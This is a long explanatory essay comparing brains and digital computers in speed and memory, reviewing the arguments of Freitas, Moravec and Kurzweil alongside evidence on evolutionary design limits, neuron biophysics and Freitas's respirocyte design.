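# Brains and machines compared in speed and memory: the arguments of Freitas, Moravec and Kurzweil

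## The argument and the terms it uses

The human brain and the digital computer both process information, so engineers can compare their speed, memory and power use. From the 1970s onward, three writers on technology, Robert Freitas, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, used this comparison to argue that nerve tissue is poor material for thinking compared with what engineers can build. They held that evolution produced a brain that works, but not the best brain that physics allows. The material and devices in which a system processes information, such as nerve tissue or silicon chips, are usually called its substrate. All three writers expected machines on an engineered substrate to overtake brains in speed and memory, and eventually in thought.

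### The three writers

Robert A. Freitas Jr., born in Maine in 1952, has degrees in physics, psychology and law. He has spent most of his career on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. The Foresight Institute's *Robert A. Freitas Jr* lists his work on medical nanorobots and self-replicating machines, including a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating space factories that he co-edited. His part in this argument grew out of an earlier interest in the possible minds of extraterrestrials. He wanted a scale that could include any thinking thing in the universe, whatever its body. Around 1977 he devised the Sentience Quotient, the base-10 logarithm of the number of bits a brain processes per second per kilogram of its mass. He described it in a privately circulated manuscript, *Xenology* (1979), and first published it in *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984),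 an article in the magazine *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact*.

Hans Moravec is a roboticist, born in Austria in 1948 and raised in Montreal. According to his biographical page, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He earned his Stanford doctorate in 1980 for a robot with a television camera, controlled remotely by a large computer, that took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. While still a graduate student, he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), in which he blamed disappointing progress in artificial intelligence on weak computers, which he estimated were a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. (His publication list dates the essay May 1975, but the text is dated 12 May 1976.) He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980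 to 2005 and co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial mobile robots. He wrote two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), and adapted the first into an article, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989).

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor also born in 1948, is known for a reading machine for blind people and for music synthesizers. He came to forecasting through business. He decided that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, not because the engineers cannot get them to work, so he began to chart how fast computers, memory and communications were improving. The charts led him to a general theory that technology improves exponentially. He published forecasts in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990 and extended them nine years later in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the book that made the argument famous, Kurzweil (2005) predicted a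 period of change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly. He condensed the argument for the magazine The Futurist in *Reinventing humanity* (2006) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

In the acknowledgements of his 2005 book, Kurzweil thanks Freitas and Moravec as expert readers of the book before publication, Freitas for nanotechnology and cosmology and Moravec for artificial intelligence and robotics.

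| Year | Writer | Work | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Moravec | *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* | Compares brain and computer in bits per second; explains why evolved designs may be wasteful |
| 1979 | Freitas | *Xenology* | First account of the Sentience Quotient |
| 1984 | Freitas | *Xenopsychology* | First published account of the same measure |
| 1988 | Moravec | *Mind Children* | Estimates the brain's computing power; proposes moving minds into machines |
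| 1989 | Moravec | *After Life* | Short version, with the case against relying on improved biology |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | Forecasts human-level machines by 2050 |
| 1998 | Moravec | *Robot* | Extends the forecast to later generations of robots |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Describes the merging of human and machine thought |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | Sets out a long list of machine advantages |
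| 2006 | Kurzweil | *Reinventing humanity* | States that genetic engineering will not close the gap |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Updates the 2005 book |

### Neurons, synapses and transistors

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. The cell pumps charged atoms across its membrane, which keeps its inside about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If they push it up far enough, typically by about 15 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, positive sodium ions rush in, and the voltage flips for about a millisecond before other channels restore it. This pulse, called a spike, sets off the same process in the next stretch of fibre and so travels to the far end without fading. A neuron's spikes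 are all about the same size, but their timing and frequency vary. The cell needs a moment to recover after each spike, which limits most neurons to hundreds of spikes per second at most, and they usually fire far less often.

The far end of the fibre comes very close to other neurons, and each of these junctions is called a synapse. At most synapses, the arriving spike causes the sending neuron to release molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, pushing its voltage up or down. The size of this push is the strength of the synapse. Strengths change with learning, and neuroscientists think much of memory consists of such changes. An adult human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and Kurzweil uses the round figure of 100 trillion for the connections between them.

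A transistor is an electronic switch. In the common type, a channel of silicon joins two contacts, and a thin layer of insulation separates the channel from a third contact, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current flow, and removing the voltage stops the current. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a circuit whose output is on unless both inputs are on. Engineers can combine enough logic gates to build circuits that add numbers or hold a value. A clock signal, which ticks a few billion times a second in current processors, synchronizes the whole chip. Large chips have tens of billions of transistors or more.

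A transistor has a single controlling input, while a neuron may combine thousands, each with its own adjustable strength, so one neuron does not correspond to one transistor. Moravec avoided this problem in 1976 by treating a neuron as having two states, firing or not firing, and as able to change state about once per millisecond. He admitted that assumptions of this sort were "not unassailable".

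### Bits, instructions and FLOP/s

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, such as the answers to a yes-or-no question. Choosing among eight takes three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, choosing among *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. A device's storage is measured in bits, and its speed in bits per second.

Moravec turned the bit into a measure of computing power that ignores what a machine consists of. He reasoned that things which compute a great deal change state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a stationary rock is easy to predict and computes almost nothing. Suppose a system can go from its present state to any of *N* next states, where state *i* has probability *pᵢ* and takes time *tᵢ* to reach. Its power is then

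power = Σ (−*pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*) / *tᵢ*

in bits per second. If all the next states are equally likely and equally quick to reach, this shrinks to log₂ *N* / *t*. His two-state neuron, switching every thousandth of a second, comes out at 1 bit per 0.001 seconds, or 1,000 bits per second.

He did the same calculation for the PDP-10, a computer then common in artificial intelligence laboratories. In one microsecond it could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. He lowered this figure to 8.5 million because many instructions lead to the same state whatever order they run in. The measure also depends on the observer. For example, a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 scores zero for an adult who knows what comes next, but more than zero for a small child.

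Engineers more often count the steps a computer performs. An instruction is one elementary operation of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. A million instructions per second make one MIPS, the unit Moravec uses in his later work. Kurzweil recalls running a program in 1968 on a one-MIPS machine, the IBM 360 Model 91, which had a million bytes of memory (a byte is eight bits) and rented for $1,000 an hour. FLOP/s, short for floating-point operations per second, counts only arithmetic on decimal numbers. It has become the usual measure because scientific computing and artificial intelligence consist mostly of such arithmetic.

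These units have no fixed conversion rate. One instruction may perform many arithmetic operations or none, and Moravec's bits per second measure changes of state, not steps of work. Kurzweil's preferred unit, "calculations per second", is less precisely defined than any of them. So when two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, some of the difference may come from what each author counted.

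### The four premises

None of the three writers set the argument out formally, but their texts share a structure that one can state in four premises.

1. Thinking depends on processing and storing information, and one can measure both in any substrate.
2. The brain that evolution produced is not the best possible design for this work.
3. Engineers can already make better parts than neurons and synapses, or will be able to.
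4. An advantage in the parts carries over to the mind that runs on them.

The premise that speed and memory can be measured puts brains and machines on a common scale. The premise about evolution gives a reason to expect that machines could rank above the brain on that scale, even before anyone has built one that does, and the premise about parts places machines there. These premises support a conclusion only about hardware, so the last premise is needed to reach a conclusion about minds.

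Freitas relies more than the other two on measurability. He wrote that all intelligent systems process information with a brain made of matter and energy, and that in general the more a brain can process in a given time, the more intelligent it can be. He warned that his measure sets only an upper limit on intellect, and that a badly programmed brain with a high score "could still be very stupid". He drew conclusions about minds from their parts only on the condition that all else was equal.

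Of the three, Moravec says the most about evolution. Evolution built animals in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and Moravec argued that working in stages saves an enormous amount of search but produces a less efficient result. He thought physics presumably permits something that does everything a human being does but is far smaller and more economical. He also compared computer hardware to aircraft engines, arguing that "with enough power anything will fly." Early aircraft designers struggled with underpowered engines, and refined aerodynamics came after the first crude successes. He expected artificial intelligence to develop the same way.

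Kurzweil bases most of his argument on the components of brains and machines. He notes that electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, while signals in mammalian brains travel at about a hundred metres per second. Machines can also recall billions of facts exactly and pass what they have learned to other machines at high speed, while people have to use language. In an imaginary conversation in one chapter, he has himself say that an intelligence built like a human brain, but with the circuits of 2004, would think at least a million times faster. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes more cautiously that neither brain size nor computer capacity is the sole determinant of intelligence, though both are "enabling factors". He expects the missing software to come largely from studying the brain and copying its methods.

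### Three claims of different strength

The claim that machines are better hardware than brains can mean at least three things, which readers and writers tend to confuse. This report calls them the present lead, the general lead and the permanent lead.

The present lead is the claim that machines already beat brains on at least one measure, and anyone can check it with existing devices. Kurzweil claimed a present lead in switching speed when he wrote in 2005 that the basic operations of neurons were several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Which is ahead depends on the measure. In 1984 Freitas calculated that, by his Sentience Quotient, the human brain outdid the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the time, by a factor of about 10,000.

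The general lead is the claim that machines will come to beat brains on every measure that matters. This is a forecast, and it claims much more than faster switching, because a machine can switch faster than a neuron and still be worse at recognising a face. Kurzweil made the claim without reservation. He wrote that within several decades information technology would encompass all human knowledge and skill, including emotional and moral intelligence. He predicted supercomputers with enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, adequate software by the mid-2020s, and a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, by the end of the 2020s. Moravec had guessed in 1989 that "superb intellectual capabilities" would be on sale by about 2030.

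The permanent lead is the claim that biology cannot catch up with machines even if people improve it. It concerns the best brain that genetic engineering could ever produce, so evidence about today's brains cannot settle it. Moravec, who stated the claim most fully, imagined later generations designing human beings with mathematics and simulation, as engineers now design aeroplanes. Such people would presumably still consist of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is easily damaged by radiation, and they would still think with neurons. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times per second, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could raise this to the billions that computer components had already reached. A genetically engineered superhuman would therefore be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Kurzweil repeated this argument in The Futurist, crediting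 Moravec, and added estimates of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one human brain and 10²⁶ for all human brains together, which he said changes to the genome would not appreciably alter. Freitas's 1984 article makes no claim about engineered brains, though it observes that animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, all score within a few points of one another on his scale.

Moravec's version is narrower than the phrase "second-rate robot" suggests. He expected future robots to contain living tissue wherever it was the best material. The handicap he meant was having to build everything, including the brain, out of proteins that a cell assembles from instructions in DNA.

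## Why evolution may leave brains short of the best possible design

Moravec gave two reasons for expecting better brains than ours to be possible. One is the protein handicap. The other, from his 1976 essay, is the number of designs a search must go through before it reaches the best one. The two reasons have different consequences for the permanent lead. If brains fall short only because evolution searched poorly, genetic engineers could in principle correct them and still use neurons, but they could not do so if the trouble lies in protein.

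### The cost of searching for a design

Moravec thought that evolution and engineering are fundamentally the same process. Both go through large numbers of possibilities, keep the best ones and combine successes from different lines of work. This search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. If a device has *n* parts and each part can be any of *k* types, there are *kⁿ* possible devices, so the time needed to test them all at a fixed rate grows exponentially with the number of parts.

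The way round this is to work in stages. Split the device into *m* subassemblies of *s* parts each, find a good version of each one separately, and then decide how to put the finished subassemblies together. Moravec described the cost in words: it grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages, apart from a small extra term for overall planning. In symbols that is roughly

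*m* × *kˢ* + *kᵐ*

If a design has thirty parts, each of two possible types, trying every combination takes 2³⁰ trials, or about a billion. Searching in stages, with six subassemblies of five parts each, takes 6 × 2⁵ = 192 trials, plus 2⁶ = 64 for the planning, or 256 in total. The staged search needs about four million times fewer trials.

Designing a device one subassembly at a time does not guarantee finding the best design. This method selects each subassembly for how well it works alone, so it rejects parts that seem poor by themselves but would have worked well in combination with others. Moravec expected the result to use more parts than it needs, in animals as much as in machines. He therefore remarked that physics presumably allows a much smaller equivalent of a human being, but that evolution on Earth had not had the time or space to develop one.

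The argument relies heavily on the word "presumably". It shows that a staged search can miss the best design, but not by how much, and a miss of ten per cent would hardly support a forecast of machines that far outclass us. It also covers only the first search, and once an organ works, selection can go on trimming it for hundreds of millions of years. Moravec himself reported signs of this. Biologists of the time had tentative wiring diagrams for a few nervous systems, including much of a sea slug's brain and the circuit that controls a locust's flight, and these showed "efficient, clever, assemblies" of neurons. He did not find this surprising, since an animal has to feed every neuron it carries.

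The argument does not favour engineers either, because they face the same exponential and deal with it in the same way. A chip designer combines ready-made logic gates instead of searching through every arrangement of transistors. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the essay he revised in 1978, argued that anything evolution has produced cannot be impossibly hard to design, because evolution works with finite resources too. He added that intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and human beings was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, yet both lines evolved large brains and eyes that form images.

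Birds provide better evidence that brains like ours are larger than they need to be. Flight limits the weight of a bird's brain, yet Moravec noted that some birds are as intelligent as the cleverest mammals. Their high neuron density partly explains this. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. More neurons per gram need not mean more computing per gram, because small neurons may have fewer connections. Still, evolution can evidently pack neurons more compactly than it has in mammals, and physics may allow them to be packed more compactly still.

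Natural selection is also limited because a mutation generally spreads only if it helps when it arises, whereas an engineer can keep working on a design through several bad versions. Moravec's formula leaves this limit out. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an essay published on the website If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of an improvement that requires five genes together. If a tenth of the population carries each gene, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, which is too rare for the combination to spread.

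The essay's best example is the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its voice box. It runs down the whole neck, loops around the main artery near the heart, and comes back up. In fish, the corresponding nerve ran straight to the gills. As necks grew longer, no single small change would have rerouted it. The giraffe's nerve is about fifteen feet long, and because of this route, its signals take ten to twenty times longer than necessary.

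### Building in protein

Genetic engineers might one day give the giraffe a shorter nerve, but Moravec thought they could not remove the handicap of being built by proteins. In an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he compared human DNA to a tape that holds about a billion carefully chosen bits. A cell copies a stretch of this tape, and a molecular machine called a ribosome strings amino acids together in the order the copy specifies. The string folds into a protein. Proteins then do most of the cell's work, including making whatever in the body is not protein. An engineer could write anything on the tape, but the ribosome would still produce proteins.

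In *Mind Children*, Moravec looked forward to machines that could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then evolve "independently of human biology and its limitations".

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that every living thing must consist of proteins folded from one-dimensional strings of amino acids, and that such mechanisms lack strength and speed. He added that the skull limits the number of connections between neurons, and that the enlargement of the cortex that set our ancestors apart from other primates happened at the slow pace of evolution. He thought machines would not be limited by a skull or by the pace of evolution.

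The claim about strength rests on good physics. A folded protein owes its shape mostly to weak attractions between neighbouring atoms, which the If Anyone Builds It essay puts at ten to perhaps a thousand times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. The essay also gives a plausible explanation of why life uses such weak material. When weak forces hold a molecule together, a random change often produces a slightly different molecule that still works, and selection can act on these variants. Changes to a stiff, tightly bonded molecule would seldom produce useful variants, so on this account evolution could hardly have got started with stronger materials.

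But Kurzweil's version is too broad in two ways. First, living things do not consist only of protein. Bone contains crystals of calcium and phosphorus, and wood owes much of its stiffness to lignin, a polymer with strong cross-links. A neuron's membrane is mostly fat, and so is the insulation around many axons. The defensible claim is that bodies consist of things that proteins can assemble in warm salty water. Second, strength matters far more to a skeleton than to a brain. Kurzweil's other complaint, that protein is slow, is relevant to minds, but the weakness of folded proteins does not establish it. It needs separate evidence about how quickly neurons signal.

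### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas worked out in detail what better materials might achieve, though for blood rather than brains. In 1995 and 1996 he designed an artificial red blood cell, the respirocyte, which Kurzweil later listed among the small robots he expected nanotechnology to produce. *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) describes a sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, with 18 billion atoms in its structure, mostly carbon arranged as in diamond. It has separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and ballast water. The gas tanks work at pressures up to 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of what he considered a conservative working stress for flawless diamond.

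Gas enters and leaves through "sorting rotors", an idea Freitas took from the nanotechnologist K. Eric Drexler. A rotor is a tiny wheel with pockets along its rim, each shaped to fit one kind of molecule. A pocket facing the blood picks up an oxygen molecule, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule into the tank. The same wheel unloads the tank when it runs backwards. Sugar from the blood supplies the energy. Gas sensors and a small computer control the rotors, so the device loads oxygen and releases carbon dioxide in the lungs and does the reverse in the rest of the body. Any one of its twelve pumping stations could fill or empty a tank in about ten seconds. Simple pressurised balls of oxygen would be useless once empty, and because they could not carry carbon dioxide away, large numbers of them would make the blood dangerously acidic.

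A natural red cell contains 270 million molecules of haemoglobin, the protein that binds oxygen. Each can bind four oxygen molecules, so the cell can hold 1.08 billion. But haemoglobin is about 95 per cent full when it leaves the lungs and still about 70 per cent full when it returns, so the tissues receive only about a quarter of what the cell can hold. A respirocyte holds 1.51 billion oxygen molecules and can release all of them.

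| | Red blood cell | Respirocyte |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and size | Disc, 7.8 by 2.6 microns | Sphere, 1 micron across |
| Volume | About 90 cubic microns | About 0.52 cubic microns |
| Oxygen molecules held | 1.08 billion | 1.51 billion |
| Oxygen molecules delivered | About 270 million | 1.51 billion |
| Delivered per cubic micron | About 3 million | About 2.9 billion |

In a summary of the design, Freitas (2000) says it delivers 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume. The numbers in the table give a ratio of about 240 for the oxygen each one holds and about 960 for the oxygen the tissues receive. His figure therefore seems to compare total capacity, in which case it understates his argument.

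He also calculated the effect of the largest safe dose, a litre of fluid that is half respirocytes. It would put 954 trillion of them into the blood, holding about 1.4 × 10²⁴ oxygen molecules, or some 55 litres of gas at ordinary pressure. A resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute, so the supply would last around 3.7 hours. Freitas's own figure is 3.8 hours without taking a breath.

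Nobody has built a respirocyte. In 2001 Freitas thought that such machines might become possible within ten to thirty years, but engineers still cannot put 18 billion atoms in their planned places. The calculations about diamond and compressed gas rest on well-understood physics. It is much less certain that rotors, engines and sensors would work together inside a living body for the twenty years he estimated. He also had only preliminary tests of how the body reacts to diamond surfaces.

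The respirocyte supports the argument even though it is only a design on paper. Red cells make up at least 80 per cent of the cells in the human body, and animals that carried oxygen badly would not have lasted long. If such an important cell can fall short of another material by a factor of several hundred, long selection does not guarantee that an organ comes close to the physical limit. The analogy with brains is weaker, though, because a red cell has to grow inside the body from food, whereas a respirocyte would have to come from a factory. Also, unlike thinking, carrying oxygen has an obvious measure of success.

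### Three reasons why an evolved trait may be improvable

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg (2008) take seriously the suspicion that evolved designs are usually better than our changes to them, and ask when this is false. They pose a challenge to any proposed improvement to human beings: if it would be so good for us, why have we not already evolved it? They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, so that old trade-offs no longer make sense. What we want may differ from what helped our ancestors reproduce. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. If none of these applies, they advise caution, because the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

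The trade-offs that limited the brain's speed and memory have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. Faster signalling takes more energy, and more storage takes more tissue, which makes a baby's head larger at birth. For most of human history, food was scarce and a large head could kill both mother and child. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have since loosened both limits, so Bostrom and Sandberg think that somewhat larger or more active brains could now be beneficial overall. Computers are much less limited, since they can draw thousands of watts and fill a building. But more brain tissue may not improve cognition very much. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the paper, gives a correlation of about 0.4 between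 brain size and cognitive ability in people, so size accounts for roughly 16 per cent of the variation in ability.

The difference between what evolution selected for and what we want probably explains more about memory. Selection favoured people who remembered what helped them to survive and raise children, and an exact record of every conversation would have been of little use for that. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a pill for better long-term memory, and insist that anyone who wants to take it should first work out why better memory might have harmed our ancestors. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. The same reasoning applies to speed. Our ancestors needed to react quickly enough to catch prey and escape predators. They would have gained nothing from being able to read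 a library in an afternoon, so our inability to do this is no evidence that it is physically hard.

Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary restrictions include things that evolution could not make at all, designs it could not reach through small beneficial steps, and improvements it has not had time to spread. Diamond is their example of something evolution could not make. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes over 6.1 electronvolts, about twenty times the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. They think it equally unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist our neurons. As for improvements that need time, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand copies of a gene to half of them.

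They say this kind of answer must show both that evolution could not use the engineer's method and that it had no other way to get the same effect. This condition gives different results for speed and memory. Evolution found other ways to speed up nerve signals, by thickening axons and wrapping them in insulation, but these signals are still far slower than those in a wire. So for speed, the restriction appears to be real.

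The argument is much less convincing for memory. Elephants and whales have brains several times the size of ours, so protein does not limit a brain to human size. Biology can also store information exactly and very densely. DNA needs only about fifty atoms per bit, as Richard Feynman pointed out in a 1959 lecture quoted in the If Anyone Builds It essay. Animals do not appear to use DNA to record facts they learn, and it may be too slow for that. But if human memory is small or unreliable, the more likely reasons are the upkeep of a better memory and the lack of need for one.

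The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolved traits are optimal. Bostrom and colleagues replied that any such error would make people too cautious. Someone who thinks too highly of evolution will reject some good improvements, but can be more confident in those that pass. That seems right for drugs and genetic changes, the cases they had in mind. The reply matters less for a computer, which leaves the evolved brain unchanged. But engineers who want a machine to do what a brain does face a similar risk, because a feature that looks like a defect, such as forgetting, may be useful.

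### Parts of the nervous system that are close to a limit

So far the evidence has favoured the three writers. But biologists have found parts of the nervous system that come very close to the best possible design.

The eye is the most famous example. Light comes in photons, and no detector can respond to less than one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flashes that people could see after a long time in the dark. They calculated that the retina had to absorb only 5 to 14 photons, spread over about 500 rods, the receptor cells for dim light. Since two photons would seldom hit the same rod, a rod must be able to respond to one. Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed this in 1979 by recording the electrical response of single rods from toads. The rest of the eye is less efficient. For the observer to see the flash, 54 to 148 photons had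 to arrive at the front of the eye, and the rods absorbed only about one in ten of them. Vertebrate eyes also have their nerves in front of the receptors, which leaves a blind spot where the nerves pass out through the retina. Octopus eyes have their nerves behind the receptors, so they have no blind spot.

Axons are another example. Thinner ones would save space and energy and let a brain fit in more of them, but Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* (*Scientific American*) that they cannot shrink much further. The membrane channels that carry a spike open when the voltage changes, and they also open at random many times a second. This does no harm in an axon of ordinary width, because a channel closes again before many ions have entered. In a very thin axon, a single open channel could let in enough ions to set off a spike that no neuron had sent. Ahmed Faisal, John White and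 Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that this noise becomes intolerable below a diameter of about a tenth of a micron, which is about the width of the thinnest axons anatomists find.

The evidence on wiring is more mixed. More than a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that nervous systems economise on space, material and time. Christopher Cherniak tested this in 1994 on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose neurons lie mostly in eleven clusters. He found that the clusters' actual order needs the least wire of all 39,916,800 possible orders. In 2006, however, Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag found that rearranging individual neurons could cut the worm's wiring by 48 per cent, and that rearranging areas of the macaque cortex could save 32 per cent. They also found a possible reason for the extra wire. Signals can cross the network in fewer steps when it has some long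 connections than when it has only the shortest possible ones.

Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin brought much of this evidence together in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015). They explain the brain by a few rules for saving space and energy: send only the information that is needed, send it as slowly as the task allows, keep wires short, and make parts as small as noise permits. These rules help explain why the brain is slow. A fast axon has to be thick, and a thick axon takes up more space and uses more energy, so a well-designed brain uses fast axons only where the speed is worth it. On their view, much of what Kurzweil regarded as poor hardware is an efficient use of space and energy.

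### Optimal in protein or optimal in any material

Sterling and Laughlin can be right about this without Moravec being wrong, because "optimal" can mean either the best brain that living cells could grow or the best device that the laws of physics allow. A brain may be optimal in the first sense and far from optimal in the second. Any brain that cells could grow is also a device that physics allows, so the best device must be at least as good as the best brain. Whether it is better depends on the measure.

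Biological materials are nearly the best possible for the sensitivity of a light detector. A rod cell in the eye responds to a single photon, the smallest amount of light that exists, and no other material can improve on that. Other materials can do better in other respects. Superconducting detectors, for example, detect over 90 per cent of the photons that reach them and time their arrival to within trillionths of a second, though they work only at a few degrees above absolute zero.

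Axon width is limited by the axon's use of ion channels, which a metal wire doesn't have. The If Anyone Builds It essay notes that the transistor gates on leading chips are less than a hundred atoms across, which is around 20 nanometres. The thinnest axons are about 100 nanometres across. So the axon is close to the best that ion channels allow, but engineers have already made smaller parts that work by a different mechanism.

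The argument of Freitas, Moravec and Kurzweil depends on a shortfall in *P*, so showing that neurons do well for things made of protein and fat does not refute it. Such evidence even supports Moravec's case for a permanent lead, in which an improved human brain would still lose to a machine, because the closer neurons already are to the best that cells can grow, the less genetic engineering could add. The same evidence does count against his argument about search, at least for small components, which selection seems to have refined thoroughly. That argument holds up better for the arrangement of parts, as the giraffe's nerve and the dense brains of parrots suggest.

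Even if brains fall short of the best design in *P*, it does not follow that engineers can build a better one. Engineers, like evolution, cannot choose freely from *P*, although Kurzweil wrote that machine intelligence would have "complete freedom of design and architecture". They have to find the design, manufacture it, pay for it and keep it cool. The respirocyte may well belong to *P*, but nobody can make one, whereas factories make transistors by the billion.

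A brain builds itself from a single cell, repairs some of its own damage and runs on food that an animal can find for itself. Every existing computer would rank below a mouse if these abilities counted, but the three writers set them aside and compared signals, operations and stored bits.

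## How fast neurons and electronic circuits signal

Speed is the easiest part of the case for machines, because nobody disputes that electronic switches are faster than neurons. A neuron takes about a millisecond to complete a step that a switch completes in a few trillionths of a second. Depending on what one measures, electronics can be as little as ten thousand times faster or more than a hundred million times faster. The best-known figures, Kurzweil's "several million" and "ten million", come from only one way of measuring the difference.

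### Why neurons take milliseconds

A spike takes time because the channels that produce it are proteins, which must change shape to open and close. The sodium channels open within a fraction of a millisecond and then block themselves, and the potassium channels that restore the voltage are slower. The cell cannot fire again until its sodium channels have reset, which takes about a millisecond, and for a few milliseconds after that it needs stronger input to fire. Measured at half its height, a spike lasts a little under a millisecond in the most common neurons of the cortex and about a third of a millisecond in some fast-firing inhibitory cells. In 2014, Andreas Ritzau-Jost and colleagues found an extreme case in nerve endings of the mouse cerebellum, where spikes last about a tenth of a millisecond. The endings pass them on reliably at about 1,000 a second.

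Before a neuron can fire, its membrane has to charge. The membrane is a thin layer of fat between two salty fluids, so it stores charge as a capacitor does, and its voltage lags behind its input. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by *V*∞, then after a time *t* the rise is

*V* = *V*∞ (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *τ* is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds in the cortex. Suppose that *τ* is 10 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. An input that would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts takes about 14 milliseconds to fire the cell. An input three times as strong takes only about 3 milliseconds, so a group of neurons can get a quick response from another neuron by firing together.

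The synapse adds another delay. Most of it comes from opening calcium channels in the sending cell, releasing the neurotransmitter, and opening channels in the receiving cell. The gap between the cells is only about 20 nanometres wide, and neurotransmitter molecules drift across it in about a microsecond. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), puts the fastest synaptic transmission at about a millisecond and the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second. He notes that electrical synapses, which pass current directly between some neighbouring neurons, can be faster, as can events inside a single dendrite.

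Most neurons stay far below that maximum, partly because every spike uses energy. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), neurons in the cortex fire up to around ten times a second, though they time their spikes to within less than a millisecond. Groups of neurons can be even more precise. People can locate a sound from a difference of about ten microseconds between its arrival at the two ears, which is a hundredth of the length of a typical spike. The brain can therefore measure time more finely than the length of a spike, even though that length limits how often a neuron can signal.

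### Along the axon and along the wire

Each stretch of an axon's membrane has to charge before it can pass a spike on. In an axon without myelin, speed increases only with the square root of the diameter. The squid's giant axon, which triggers its escape, is about half a millimetre wide and carries spikes at roughly 25 metres per second.

Vertebrates get the same speed from a much thinner fibre by wrapping it in myelin, a fatty insulation. Myelin reduces both the charge the membrane must store and the current that leaks out, so voltage changes spread quickly beneath it. Only the small gaps in the insulation need channels to renew the spike. The speed is proportional to the fibre's diameter, at about 6 metres per second for each micron, so a fibre about 4 microns wide can match the squid's axon.

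Thin unmyelinated axons in the cortex often carry spikes at less than 1 metre per second. Most long myelinated fibres in the brain carry them at between a few metres per second and 20, and the fastest nerves in the body reach about 100 or slightly more. Kurzweil's figure of 100 metres per second for mammalian brains is therefore close to the maximum, which favours brains in his comparison with machines.

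In a cable or on a circuit board, signals travel at about half to two-thirds of the speed of light, or up to 200 million metres per second. They are much slower inside a chip, where the wires are thin enough for resistance to matter and, like a neuron's membrane, take time to charge. Engineers add amplifiers along the longer wires to renew the signal, as the gaps in myelin renew a spike. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on nanotechnology, observes in *Brain limits* that as gates get faster and smaller, getting a signal from one to the next becomes a major problem.

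### Where "ten million times" comes from

The ratio has changed with the computers of the day. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, compared a machine that took a million simple steps per second with neurons that could switch a thousand times per second, which made the machine only a thousand times faster. He also described an experimental superconducting device, the Josephson junction, that could switch in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a billion times faster than a neuron.

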